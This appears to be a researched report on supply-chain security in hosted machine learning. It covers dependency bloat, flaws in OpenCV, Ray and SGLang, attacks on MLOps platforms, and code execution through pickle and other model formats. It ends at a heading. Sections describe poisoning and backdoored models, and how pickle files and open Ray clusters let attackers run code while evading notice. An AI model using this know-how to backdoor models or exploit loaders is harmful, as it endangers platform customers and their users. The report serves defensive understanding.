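# Supply-chain risks in machine learning as a service: software bugs, malicious code and open datasets

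## What does a machine-learning service take from others?

Machine learning as a service (MLaaS) is a form of cloud computing in which a provider rents out the computers and software for building and running machine-learning models. Customers access the service over the internet and pay by use. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell it. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes more from data than from hand-written rules. Its *weights* are the numbers, often millions or billions of them, that determine its output for a given input. During *training*, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model makes fewer errors on a collection of examples.

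Most of what goes into such a model comes from people other than the provider and the customer. The *platform*, meaning the provider's service and the computers behind it, runs largely on open-source software, and customers bring public models and datasets to it. The *supply chain* of a model or service is all the third-party code, models, data and build tools that go into it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US standards agency NIST's reference work on attacks against AI, that AI is software and so has the usual weaknesses of a software supply chain, such as reliance on third-party packages. AI development also adds dependencies that ordinary software lacks, such as scraped data and models trained by others.

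### Forms of the service

*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) describes the early services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and a smaller company, BigML, as interfaces through which a customer uploads data, starts the training and then queries the model, without seeing what happens in between. According to *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017), some clouds also ran marketplaces where third-party developers could upload arbitrary training programs and other customers could pay to use them.

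Amazon's cloud business, AWS, now sells the main forms of MLaaS under the name SageMaker, including managed training. *VerIDeep* (2018) describes the usual arrangement, in which the provider supplies the processors and the software environment, the customer chooses an algorithm, and the bill depends on time and resources. AWS's *Train a Model with Amazon SageMaker* describes three levels of managed training: a no-code tool that picks the algorithm itself, ready-made algorithms, and the customer's own scripts and containers. A container holds a program together with the libraries and system files it needs, and runs apart from other programs on the same machine. It starts from a stored file called an image. SageMaker uses images to train and serve all models, so even customers who write no code depend on them.

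*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset for a particular task, and it costs far less than training a model from scratch. In hosted inference, the platform runs a trained model at a network address, called an endpoint, to which other programs send inputs. Platforms also offer catalogues of ready-made models. SageMaker's catalogue, JumpStart, holds public and proprietary models, and a company can set up a private version containing only models it has approved. The largest outside source is Hugging Face, a model hub, or public site where people share models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Deploying on AWS* describes how to deploy any model on the hub to a managed endpoint.

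As the provider takes over more of the work, the customer chooses fewer of the parts. The number of parts doesn't fall.

### One fine-tuning job and its inputs

Suppose a firm sells kitchenware online and wants a program that sorts customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable. It has few labelled reviews of its own, so it fine-tunes a public text model on a public dataset of labelled reviews and hosts the result on a cloud platform. AWS's *Hugging Face Sentiment Classification*, a tutorial that includes the log of a run from April 2022, follows almost exactly these steps. Its software versions are now old, but the same kind of job is still a standard offering.

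The run starts in a notebook (an interactive page of code), which installs some Python packages and downloads SST-2, a Stanford dataset with 67,349 training samples from film reviews. The notebook then fetches a tokenizer, which cuts text into small units and gives each a number, uses it to convert the data, and copies the result into cloud storage. The platform starts a machine, downloads a container image onto it, and copies in the data and the firm's training script. The script fetches DistilBERT, a small English language model, from the hub, trains it for one pass over the data and saves the result. AWS billed 1,803 seconds for this. One more command deploys the model to an endpoint.

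| Input | What it does in the job | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Base image | Provides the operating system, Python and common libraries in one file | The platform, which packs up mostly open-source software |
| GPU software | Lets programs compute on graphics processors; CUDA is the usual example | Nvidia |
| Framework | Does the arithmetic of training and inference; here PyTorch | The PyTorch project |
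| Python packages | Load models, handle data, talk to cloud storage | Hugging Face, AWS and many independent maintainers |
| Pre-trained weights | Give the fine-tuning its starting point | Whoever published the model on the hub |
| Tokenizer and configuration files | Turn text into numbers; state the model's size and shape | The same publisher |
| Dataset | Provides the labelled examples | Stanford researchers |
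| Build tools | Assemble images; compile, publish and install packages | Open-source projects and code-hosting companies |

The row for Python packages leaves out the most. A *dependency* is a package that another package needs in order to work, and it is *transitive* if only another dependency needs it. The notebook's install command names four packages, but the log shows that 29 were installed, including 25 that the command did not name. The installer also warned of conflicts with three packages already on the machine, but finished anyway. This is a small case by current standards. In *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz counted 305 direct and transitive dependencies for Hugging Face's Transformers library, compared with 14 for the widely used web library requests.

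The install command also installs the newest releases without specifying version numbers, so running it again a week later could bring in different code. The training script downloads DistilBERT from the hub by name alone, so it gets whatever the hub serves under that name that day. The notebook and the training container are separate environments, so the firm has two sets of packages to worry about. AWS's *Resources for using Hugging Face with Amazon SageMaker AI* promises regular security patches for the container images, but this doesn't cover packages the firm installs itself.

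The supply chain extends further upstream than the table, which covers only the firm's direct suppliers. *Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) traces it backwards from the person who uses an application, through the application and the model, to the people and tools that collect, select, clean and label the data. Whoever trained DistilBERT chose the text it learned from, and that text affects the firm's classifier even though the firm never sees it. The paper also includes a loop in which end users become suppliers, as would happen if the firm later retrained its classifier on reviews from its own site. The firm can become a supplier too, since the job outputs a weights file, a configuration file and tokenizer files, which are what other people download from a hub.

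### A bug, malicious code or bad data

The firm can inherit three kinds of problem from these inputs: accidental bugs, malicious code and bad data. They differ in what an attacker has to do and in who gets hurt.

A bug is a mistake that a well-meaning programmer left in a package. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program writes more data than fits into the memory it set aside, and the surplus overwrites whatever is next to it. The flaw may do no harm until someone discovers it and finds a way to send it a suitable input, for instance through the firm's public endpoint. In the worst case, that person gains *remote code execution*, the ability to run programs of their choice on someone else's computer. The firm is harmed first, and so are end users if the endpoint leaks what they typed. If the flaw is in an image that the platform supplies to everyone, every customer who uses that image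 has it, and the platform may be exposed too. Attackers normally target the computer, but a bug can also make the model's answers wrong with no attacker involved. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which implementation errors in a framework caused serious prediction errors.

Malicious code is written to do harm, so an attacker does not first have to discover a flaw. It can run as soon as the firm installs a package or opens a file. Even some model files can do this, because they use pickle, Python's format for saving objects, which can contain instructions that run on loading. Inside a training job, the code has the job's permissions. The job must read training data from storage and write the finished model back, so the code can copy the data or alter the model. If the code also breaks out of its container, the damage spreads to the platform and to other customers. Security researchers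 use the term *cross-tenant access* for cases where one customer of a shared platform reaches another's data, models or computers.

Isolation helps a good deal here, but it can't be complete. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* considers a training program written by an attacker and running on an honest, well-isolated platform. Even without a network connection, the program can leak the data through the trained model it has to output.

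Bad data changes a model's behaviour without running any malicious code. The training software works correctly, but the weights it produces reflect whatever an attacker or a careless person put into the examples. The platform itself is usually unharmed, while the firm makes decisions based on wrong outputs and its end users bear the consequences. Other customers are at risk only if the model is shared, for example through a catalogue. Careless data is also common. Labellers make mistakes, and a model trained on film reviews may misjudge reviews of kitchenware, because "unpredictable" is praise for a thriller but a complaint about an oven.

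A single download can fall into all of these categories. For example, a pre-trained model on a hub may come with a weights file that contains hidden instructions, a loading script with an accidental bug, and weights trained on tampered data.

### Attacks on the model

In *data poisoning*, an attacker inserts or changes training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment on a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. When 8% of the training samples were malicious, the dose changed by about 75% for half of the patients.

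A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen signal, the trigger. In the standard demonstration, a classifier for US street signs recognises ordinary stop signs but reports a speed limit when a stop sign has a particular sticker on it. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, and a supplier who trains the model can also build one in directly. The attacker must both plant the behaviour and present the trigger, and Vassilev and colleagues note that no other attack in the literature requires control over both training data and later inputs. A backdoored model can still do well on the reviews that the kitchenware firm holds back for testing, because none of them contains the trigger.

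*Evasion* changes the input rather than the model, for example by adding faint noise to an X-ray so that a "normal" reading becomes "abnormal". *Model stealing*, or model extraction, means sending a model enough queries to learn its parameters or build a working copy. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who recovered a credit-risk model on BigML with 1,150 queries in under ten minutes. Both attacks can work through queries alone, which a hosted endpoint lets every user send, so neither needs a compromised supplier. A compromised supplier can make both easier, though. Gao and colleagues describe code that weakens the model's resistance to such attacks without tampering with the operating system.

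### The 2019 taxonomy

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* was among the first industry attempts to list these risks in one place. Researchers at Microsoft and Harvard wrote it after counting more than 200 papers on adversarial failures in two years. They wanted a common vocabulary for engineers, incident responders, lawyers and policymakers. Microsoft then changed its development process so that engineers building machine-learning systems work from a list of such threats before release.

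The catalogue has eleven intentional failures and six unintentional ones. For each intentional failure it states whether the attacker breaks confidentiality, integrity or availability, and whether the attack violates access in the traditional sense, the way a break-in does. Seven get a "no", including poisoning, evasion and model stealing, since the attacker there only does what any user may do. The four that get a "yes" are the ones closest to the supply chain:

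- A malicious provider recovers the customer's training data from the model.
- An attacker tampers with a public model that others download.
- A malicious provider, to whom the customer has outsourced the training, delivers a model with a backdoor.
- An attacker exploits an ordinary flaw, such as a buffer overflow, in software on which the system depends.

The catalogue's example of a tampered model comes from the public collection of models for Caffe, an older framework. One model did not match the digital fingerprint that its authors had published, and 22 had no fingerprint. Siva Kumar and colleagues read the mismatch as a sign of tampering, but somebody may have updated the model and forgotten to publish a new fingerprint. Nobody can tell which happened without further records.

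The separation was useful because an engineer would fix a buffer overflow and a backdoor in quite different ways, but it fits the firm's situation less well. It puts bad data on the "no" side of the access question and bad code on the "yes" side, though both may arrive over the same connection in the same minute. It also has no obvious place for a package to which the maintainer, or someone who stole the maintainer's password, added hostile code. Such a package is neither a tampered model nor an accidental flaw that an outsider exploits. The catalogue comments that, when a dependency is exploited, a trusted party is misusing its access. That comment suits the hostile package better than it suits the example beside it, in which somebody sends a corrupt image to a recognition system.

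Later frameworks widened the list. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) describes the company's 2020 work with the non-profit MITRE and 11 other organisations on a matrix of attacks, which has since grown into MITRE ATLAS. Governments began to treat the supply chain as a subject of its own more recently. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warned that pre-trained models and third-party datasets can arrive already compromised, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations* lists agencies from eight countries, including Canada, that support the same advice. The New Zealand edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists the parts to manage as data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. These cover every row of the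 firm's table.

Research has not covered those parts evenly. *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed work on the supply chain of large language models and sorted it by component. Data, models, prompts and code accounted for 71.9% of the classifications, hosting and cloud platforms for 3.6%, and development and deployment tools for 2.6%. Some of the imbalance is a matter of scope. NIST's taxonomy, for example, deliberately leaves attacks on the platforms to traditional cybersecurity. But attackers have no reason to respect that boundary, and the firm's classifier depends on components on both sides of it.

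## How do bugs in open-source frameworks reach hosted models?

Suppose the kitchenware firm adds a second model to sort the photographs that customers attach to their reviews. Before the model can process a photograph, a library has to turn the file into a grid of numbers. The firm probably did not choose that library and may not know its name, yet the library processes files from anyone who uploads a picture. If it mishandles a malformed file, the program may crash, the model may give a wrong answer, or an attacker may take control of the machine.

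### Image libraries under the early frameworks

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, looked for such mistakes in Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, three popular frameworks of the time. They divided an application into three layers, from top to bottom: the developer's own program and model, the framework, and the packages the framework uses for jobs such as reading images and sound. Developers usually see only the top layer. TensorFlow 1.2.1 had more than 887,000 lines of code and used 97 Python modules. Caffe had only about 127,000 lines but relied on 137 libraries.

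The researchers found dozens of flaws, and 15 received a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. All 15 were in the bottom layer, including 11 in OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library. Neither of the two flaws listed for TensorFlow was in TensorFlow's own code.

The listed threat for 12 of the 15 bugs was a crash or a denial of service, in which the program stops responding to its users. One of these bugs was in numpy, the standard Python package for numerical work. A function that pads arrays looped endlessly when given an empty one, and a specially made sound file could trigger this in a sample TensorFlow program that classifies street noises. An attacker could send such a file to a hosted endpoint again after every restart.

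Causing a wrong prediction is harder than causing a crash. When OpenCV reads a BMP image, it sets aside some memory and copies the pixels into it. Because of a flaw in this code, a malformed file could make the copying start outside that memory. The same program also keeps the model's answer in memory, so the stray bytes could replace it with a different answer. An attacker would need to know or control where the answer is stored, whereas almost any stray write can cause a crash. Retraining would not help, because the model has worked correctly and its weights are intact. Xiao and colleagues also suggested that an attacker could divert the program so that it skips the model. They argued that both attacks were possible but did not demonstrate either.

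The researchers did demonstrate control of the machine. A BMP file states how many colours its palette contains. OpenCV had room for 256 but did not check the number in the file, so a larger number made it write past the end of that space in memory. With a crafted image, the researchers got one of Caffe's sample programs to open a remote shell, a command line that someone can operate from another computer. They demonstrated this only on sample code, but they pointed out that outsiders could attack a cloud service that accepts images over the network in the same way.

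The developers of the affected packages confirmed the flaws and patched many of them, and PyTorch has long since replaced Torch. Other researchers soon found flaws in the middle layer too. A security team at the Chinese company Tencent reported one in TensorFlow itself about a month later, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Finds Vulnerabilities in Google’s AI System* (2017). In *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied 3,049 vulnerabilities in TensorFlow, Caffe, OpenCV, Keras and PyTorch. Comparing that figure with the earlier 15 wouldn't measure growth, because one team found the 15 through its own testing, while the later study collected vulnerabilities that many people had reported.

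### From the library to the running job

The flaw in OpenCV reached Caffe's users without anyone making a second mistake, because Caffe's developers used OpenCV to read images and installing Caffe also installed OpenCV. On a hosted platform, the provider then packs the framework and its libraries into a container image, and the customer's job starts from that image.

A fix has to follow the same path. After the library's developers publish a corrected version, any package that includes its own copy needs a new release, the provider has to rebuild the image, and the customer has to start the next job or endpoint from it. A container that is already running keeps its old files until somebody replaces it. The customer's own packages may also hold the fix back. Anyscale develops Ray, a framework for spreading Python programs over many machines. After fixing a flaw in Ray known as CVE-2025-62593,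 the company warned that old versions can survive in base images, long-lived notebooks, and lockfiles, which specify the exact version of every package.

This makes it hard for the kitchenware firm to decide whether to pin its software to specific versions. Its install command currently doesn't. Pinning would prevent unexpected changes, but it would also keep any flaw that the maintainers have since fixed, so someone would have to keep the list of versions up to date.

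One advantage of hosting is that the provider can fix a flaw for every customer at once if the flaw is in software the provider runs itself.

### Platforms for managing machine-learning work

Security researchers have since examined the software around the model, including MLOps platforms, which automate training, track finished models and put them into service. Companies can run open-source platforms on their own machines, and some developers also sell theirs as a hosted service. For *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024), researchers at the software-security company JFrog attacked six popular open-source platforms and reported more than 20 CVEs.

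They divided the vulnerabilities they found into inherent and implementation vulnerabilities. An inherent vulnerability follows from how a format or feature is meant to work. For example, many model formats can run code when someone loads a file, and removing that ability would break the format. Inherent vulnerabilities usually get no CVE and no patch, so users have to know about them. An implementation vulnerability is a mistake in a particular program, which its developers can correct. Model-loading code can have such mistakes too, as CVE-2026-4372 in Hugging Face's Transformers library shows.

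The researchers also combined the two kinds. MLflow, a platform for tracking and storing models, uses settings files called recipes, which should be harmless. A mistake in MLflow allowed someone to put web-page code into a recipe and have it appear in the output. That code would have limited effects in an ordinary web page, but Jupyter, the notebook program that many data scientists use, runs it with access to the whole notebook, and a notebook can run any Python. Opening a stranger's recipe in Jupyter could therefore give the stranger control of the machine that hosts the notebook. MLflow's developers can fix their mistake, but Jupyter's behaviour would remain, so another mistake like it could have the same effect.

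JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024) followed three months later, with 22 vulnerabilities in 15 machine-learning projects. Several involved ordinary mistakes in checking who may do what:

- In Weave, a toolkit for evaluating language-model applications, a user with few rights could read any file on the server. One file held administrators' access keys in plain text.
- Deep Lake, a database for training data, put the name of a requested dataset straight into a system command. Someone who could choose the name could add commands to it.
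- Mage, a tool for building data pipelines, had a command line in its web page. A deleted user who had never been allowed to use it could get in afterwards, because the login token stayed valid for up to 30 days and the program skipped the check on the user's role when it no longer found a user.
- In ZenML Cloud, a hosted service, a person whom a customer had invited only to view a server could become its administrator. The attacker created a new role in their own organisation and named the customer's server in it, and the service did not check whether the two belonged together.

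The Weave flaw shows how a bug can enable a supply-chain attack. An attacker with an administrator's key can add code to the models stored on the server. When the administrator's colleagues later load one of those models, the code runs on their computers, so the attacker doesn't have to attack them directly.

### ShadowMQ and copied code

A flaw can also spread between programs that don't depend on each other, if one developer copies another's code. In *ShadowMQ*, Lumelsky (2025) traced a case of this among inference servers, which load a model and answer requests to it. Lumelsky works for Oligo, which sells security monitoring.

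Large models often need several processors or machines, and the processes that share the work have to exchange messages. Many inference servers do this with ZeroMQ, a messaging library. Its Python version has a convenient function that receives a message and uses pickle to turn it back into a Python object. Because pickle can run code contained in the message, anyone who can send a message to such a process can run code on the machine. This may be tolerable on a sealed network, but several inference servers accepted messages over ordinary network connections without checking who had sent them.

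Lumelsky first noticed this in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's software for running its language models, and then found nearly the same code elsewhere. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a popular inference server, began with the words "Adapted from vLLM", another server with the same flaw. The developers of Modular's Max Server had borrowed code from both vLLM and SGLang. These examples don't show that programmers at vLLM or Nvidia copied Meta's code, and they may have chosen the same convenient function independently.

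| Software | Response | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data | October 2024 |
| vLLM | Replaced the vulnerable engine with a newer one | May 2025 |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that the sender holds a secret key | May 2025 |
| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data-only format | June 2025 |
| SGLang | Made incomplete fixes | By November 2025 |
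| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | No fix | By November 2025 |

vLLM's fix came seven months after Meta's. Vulnerability scanners usually compare a project's list of dependencies with a catalogue of known flaws, and copied code does not appear on that list. A warning about vLLM would therefore not have reached a firm that used only SGLang.

SGLang also shows how long a repair can take when the same mistake occurs in many places. In March 2026, the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that passes reports of flaws to developers and publishes them, reported that two of SGLang's optional features still accepted pickle messages from unknown senders. Version 0.5.10 fixed this. The center told the maintainers about three further flaws on 2 April. When it published *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) 46 days later, it had received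 no reply and there was no patch. One of the three flaws was another pickle message channel, open to every network interface by default. In July it published *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), again without a patch or a reply. The maintainers had begun to replace pickle throughout the program, but the setting that permits it was still on by default.

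An attacker can exploit any of these flaws only if the operator has switched on the relevant feature and the attacker can reach the server over the network. A cloud provider that lets outsiders send only ordinary requests through a gateway would keep them away from the message channels, but the gateway would not help if the attacker already had a program running on the same internal network.

It is much less clear how many services were open to attack. SGLang's project page lists Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, AWS and Oracle Cloud among its adopters, but the list doesn't give any service's version or network settings. Lumelsky found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet and judged that some clearly belonged to working inference servers. ZeroMQ also has many uses outside AI, so the total doesn't show how many models were vulnerable.

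Neither figure measures how many language-model projects depend on a package with a known flaw. Even an exact count would be hard to interpret. In a library with hundreds of dependencies, such as Transformers, a scanner may well find a known flaw on most days, but that flaw may be in a function the project never uses or in one that handles every request. Finding out which requires tracing the code from the endpoint to the flaw, and few customers of a hosted service can do that for software they did not write.

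### ShadowRay and the disputed flaw

Security researchers and Ray's developers disagreed about whether the software had a flaw. A cluster, a group of machines running Ray, accepts jobs through a network interface and runs them. In the 2023 versions, the interface did not check who sent a job. The researchers reported this as CVE-2023-48022, along with four other problems.

In its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale stated that it had fixed the other four and that this one was neither a vulnerability nor a bug. It argued that Ray is designed to run whatever code its users send, so anyone who can reach a cluster can run code on it, and operators must therefore restrict network access. Anyscale had considered adding a login but feared that users would rely on it too much and neglect network security. It conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication in a later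 release as an extra layer.

Attackers soon began using the open interface. Oligo described the first campaign in March 2024 and named it ShadowRay. According to *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), the attackers had compromised thousands of servers, where they mined cryptocurrency, stole passwords and keys, and copied data from live AI workloads. A new group, possibly active since September 2024, was still operating in November 2025. Its members sent a job to an exposed cluster and then used Ray's own scheduler to start their program on every machine in it. Neither group had to break in, because Ray was working as its developers had designed it. The new group read the error messages in Ray's job history to find out why an attempt had failed, and limited processor use to about 60% so that the owners would not notice. They also shut down rival groups' programs.

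Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet in late 2025, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Only some of these servers were vulnerable or compromised, and others were decoys that researchers had set up to observe attackers. The campaign did not involve Anyscale's own hosted service.

Anyscale's reasoning holds for a cluster on a closed network, where a login would add little protection. But many people run Ray on open networks, and JFrog called the demand for a strictly controlled network unreasonable because so few operators can meet it. JFrog found the same weakness in Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow, whose default settings let anyone who could reach the platform run code on it. JFrog classed missing authentication as an implementation vulnerability, while Anyscale in effect treats it as inherent. The label matters because an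 ordinary CVE lists which version to install, and for two years Ray's users had no such version.

Ray 2.52.0 added the login in late 2025. Anyscale announced it as "opt-out", but NVD's *CVE-2025-34351 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says it stays off unless the operator turns it on. Ray's *Token Authentication*, in the project's documentation, also gives the default as "disabled". Anyscale has since announced that it is working on changing the default. The original entry, MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022*, still includes the company's objection that the report is irrelevant.

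### Is machine-learning software less secure?

JFrog claims that machine-learning projects have more security vulnerabilities than established kinds of software, such as web servers, and supports this with one comparison. Over two years, MLflow had 15 critical CVEs and Jenkins, an older server for building and testing software, had two. The company's researchers said this was because the oldest open-source MLOps platforms were only about five years old and AI experts are usually not security experts. TechRadar's *Open source machine learning systems are highly vulnerable to security threats* presented the claim as a finding about the whole field. It also called MLflow the most vulnerable platform, though a comparison with Jenkins could not show that.

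A comparison of two programs is too little evidence for such a broad claim. Jenkins is much older than MLflow, so the difference may come from age, as JFrog's first reason implies, and a new build server might do just as badly. Jenkins also gets many of its features from separate plugins, and a count of flaws in the core program would miss those in the plugins. Severity ratings are uncertain too. The Hacker News (2025) gives two scores out of ten for the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack, 6.3 and 9.3, and only the higher one would make it count as critical.

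More searching very probably explains part of the difference. A flaw enters the catalogue only after someone has found and reported it, and many researchers have recently turned to machine-learning software, some of them collecting rewards for each report. JFrog found 22 flaws in months of work on machine-learning projects, but it did not search 15 web servers of similar size and age with the same effort for comparison. The search method also affects which flaws are found. Xiao and colleagues used fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs and watching for failures. Many fuzzing tools look for inputs that make the program run new parts of its code. Almost every image makes a neural network run the same code, so these tools get little guidance there and may miss errors in the model's own calculations.

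The CVE catalogue can also make machine-learning software look safer than it is. The ZenML Cloud flaw received no CVE because it was in a hosted service, and inherent vulnerabilities usually receive none either. A customer who judges a cloud platform by its CVE entries may therefore miss most of the provider's own flaws.

Lai and colleagues concluded that flaws in deep-learning systems are harder to detect and fix, which would matter more to a customer than the number of flaws. All 3,049 of their cases come from deep-learning software, so the total can't show whether other software has fewer.

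The missing logins support JFrog's view better than the company's count of CVEs does. Extra searching can uncover hidden mistakes sooner, but anyone who installed Seldon Core, MLRun or Metaflow with the default settings could have seen that the platform ran code without requiring a login. That weakness comes from the projects' choice of defaults, and exists regardless of how many researchers look for it. Comparing these projects with a server as old as Jenkins can't show whether the weakness is specific to machine learning or common to young software.

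## How can loading a model run someone else's code?

An attacker has to find an open Ray cluster on the network to misuse it, but victims of a malicious model download the attacker's code and start it themselves, often with one line copied from a tutorial. Code running when a model loads is one of the inherent vulnerabilities JFrog described, so users can't rely on a patch to fix it.

### What a saved model contains

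To classify a review, a program needs the model's weights and a description of how many layers the model has, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. While the model is in use, this information sits in memory as Python objects, which combine data with the functions that work on it. To save the model, a program converts the objects into a sequence of bytes, which is called serialization. To load it, another program rebuilds the objects from those bytes.

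*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) distinguishes formats that store a whole model from formats that store only part of it, usually the weights. Anyone who loads a weights file has to get the rest of the model elsewhere. A whole-model file loads with one command, but it must contain instructions for rebuilding the model's objects, and an attacker can write those instructions.

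### How pickle rebuilds a model

A pickle file stores the directions for rebuilding an object as a small program. Python runs this program on a simple virtual machine, which reads the instructions in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile where it adds and removes items at the top. Most instructions do routine work, such as creating a number or starting a list. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) singles out three kinds that matter for security: instructions that import a function or other object from a Python package, call it, or alter an existing object.

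Honest models need these instructions as well. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, give the example of a model that contains a tensor, which is a grid of numbers, and a library function that reads tensors from a weights file. When a program saves the model, the tensor object supplies a reference to that function and the arguments it will need, here the name of the weights file. Pickle writes both into the saved file. Loading then takes four steps:

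1. The virtual machine imports the function and puts it on the stack.
2. It puts the arguments on top.
3. It takes both off, calls the function with those arguments and puts the result on the stack.
4. At the stop instruction, it returns the object on top of the stack, which is the finished model.

A real model repeats the first three steps many times. The pickle virtual machine never checks whether the function it calls has anything to do with models. Python's standard library has functions that pass commands to the operating system, and a pickle file can name one of those as easily as it can name a function that reads tensors.

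Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, illustrated this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They added instructions to the network's saved file so that loading it also listed the contents of the current folder. An attacker would pick a more harmful command and could leave the original instructions in place so that the model still worked.

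The command runs with the permissions of the program that loads the model. A platform that runs models uploaded by its users is therefore also at risk, as the security company Wiz showed on Hugging Face.

Kellas and colleagues trace public warnings about pickle back to 2011. Qin and colleagues still found it in 9.3% of the popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026. People use pickle because it can save almost any Python object without extra work, and because PyTorch, joblib and other tools build their own formats on it. A file's name may not show that it contains pickle. PyTorch, for example, packs the pickle instructions into a ZIP archive, which can have an extension such as .bin or .pt.

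### Python files, configuration, graphs and templates

A publisher may invent a type of model that the user's library doesn't include. The publisher can then upload Python files along with the weights, and the library downloads and runs them. Hugging Face's Transformers library is supposed to do this only if the user changes the trust_remote_code option from its default of false to true, which allows any code in the files to run.

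PyTorch Hub is mostly a way to fetch models from GitHub. Its loading command downloads a repository and runs the script it finds there. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) describes a circle of trust around such features, in which users rely on the platform's defaults, the platform relies on publishers to behave carefully, and publishers rely on the platform to isolate and verify code. The code may well run without any of them having read it.

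Loading a configuration file can also be unsafe, even though the file usually contains only names and numbers in JSON, because the loading program may treat a name as a reference to code. If the file gives a layer's type, the program looks up the Python class of that name and creates an object from it. A program that accepts any name will also accept functions that have nothing to do with layers. Keras, a library for building neural networks, also has a Lambda layer, which lets a developer use any Python expression as a layer. A saved model that uses one may contain compiled Python code.

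Code can also be part of the model's calculation. TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a model as a graph of connected operations. Most operations do arithmetic, but some read files or use the network, and an attacker can put those in the graph. Digregorio and colleagues cite work in which Zhu and others abused such operations during inference, so the damage may occur at the first prediction rather than at loading. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, consider it impractical to block these operations because harmless models use them too. TensorFlow's developers describe the format as insecure for models from untrusted sources.

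ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, also stores a graph, but limits it to predefined operators. Researchers disagree about how safe this is. Casey and colleagues list ONNX as unsafe and demonstrated an attack by hiding a command in a model's metadata. The attack works only if the victim is tricked into running the metadata or uses a loading script from the attacker, and such a script could run malicious code without the model. Digregorio and colleagues judge that the restricted operators make arbitrary code execution unlikely, which seems a fairer assessment. Kellas and colleagues add that an attacker might misuse some ONNX operations in particular settings, but they knew of no real attack.

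The metadata of GGUF, a 2023 format for running language models efficiently, can include a chat template, a short text in a templating language that arranges a conversation into the model's input format. Templates can contain conditions and loops, so the program has to execute them. In a restricted environment, a hostile template can still change the text that the model receives but has little access to the computer. Without the restriction, it may be able to reach ordinary Python functions. Kellas and colleagues group GGUF with the formats that have no known dangerous operations, but this classification describes how the format stores weights. The safety of a template depends on the program that runs it.

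### Safetensors

Hugging Face released Safetensors in September 2022 as a replacement for pickle. A Safetensors file consists of a JSON header, which describes the tensors, and the numbers themselves. The format has no instruction for importing or calling anything, and independent security audits have supported its design. A customer who loads only a Safetensors file therefore avoids the risk of pickle running code during loading.

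Safetensors files can't store the model's architecture. The code for that has to come from the installed library or from Python files in the model's repository, and in the second case the user must again decide whether to enable trust_remote_code. The library also still reads the configuration file. Safetensors doesn't protect against a model that someone trained to misbehave, since its weights are still valid numbers.

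Many repositories also contain more than one model file. Publishers who convert a model to Safetensors often keep the pickle version for older programs. Kellas and colleagues also found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 with an extra pickle file recording the training settings. The large developers had released the original models in safe formats, and other people added the pickle file when they fine-tuned and shared them.

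Converting an untrusted model can run malicious code. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a conversion function in Transformers that ran text from the model as Python code without checking it. An attacker could take over the computer of anyone who converted a malicious file.

### Weights-only loading in PyTorch

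PyTorch's developers kept pickle but restricted its virtual machine. In weights-only mode, the default since version 2.6, a file can import only functions and classes from a short approved list. These are enough to rebuild tensors and simple values. An instruction that names a system command produces an error.

Some legitimate models need more than the list allows. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only as pickle, and 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one model that the restricted mode would not load. Users can add names to the list, but they have to decide for themselves which ones are safe. They can also switch the mode off. Models for flair, a text-processing library, need functions that are not on the list, so its developers switched the mode off inside the library's own loading function, and anyone who calls that function loses the protection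 without choosing to.

PyTorch's weights-only restriction has also failed. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes CVE-2025-32434, a flaw from April 2025 that let a crafted file run code even in weights-only mode. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 in the US vulnerability database.

### PickleBall

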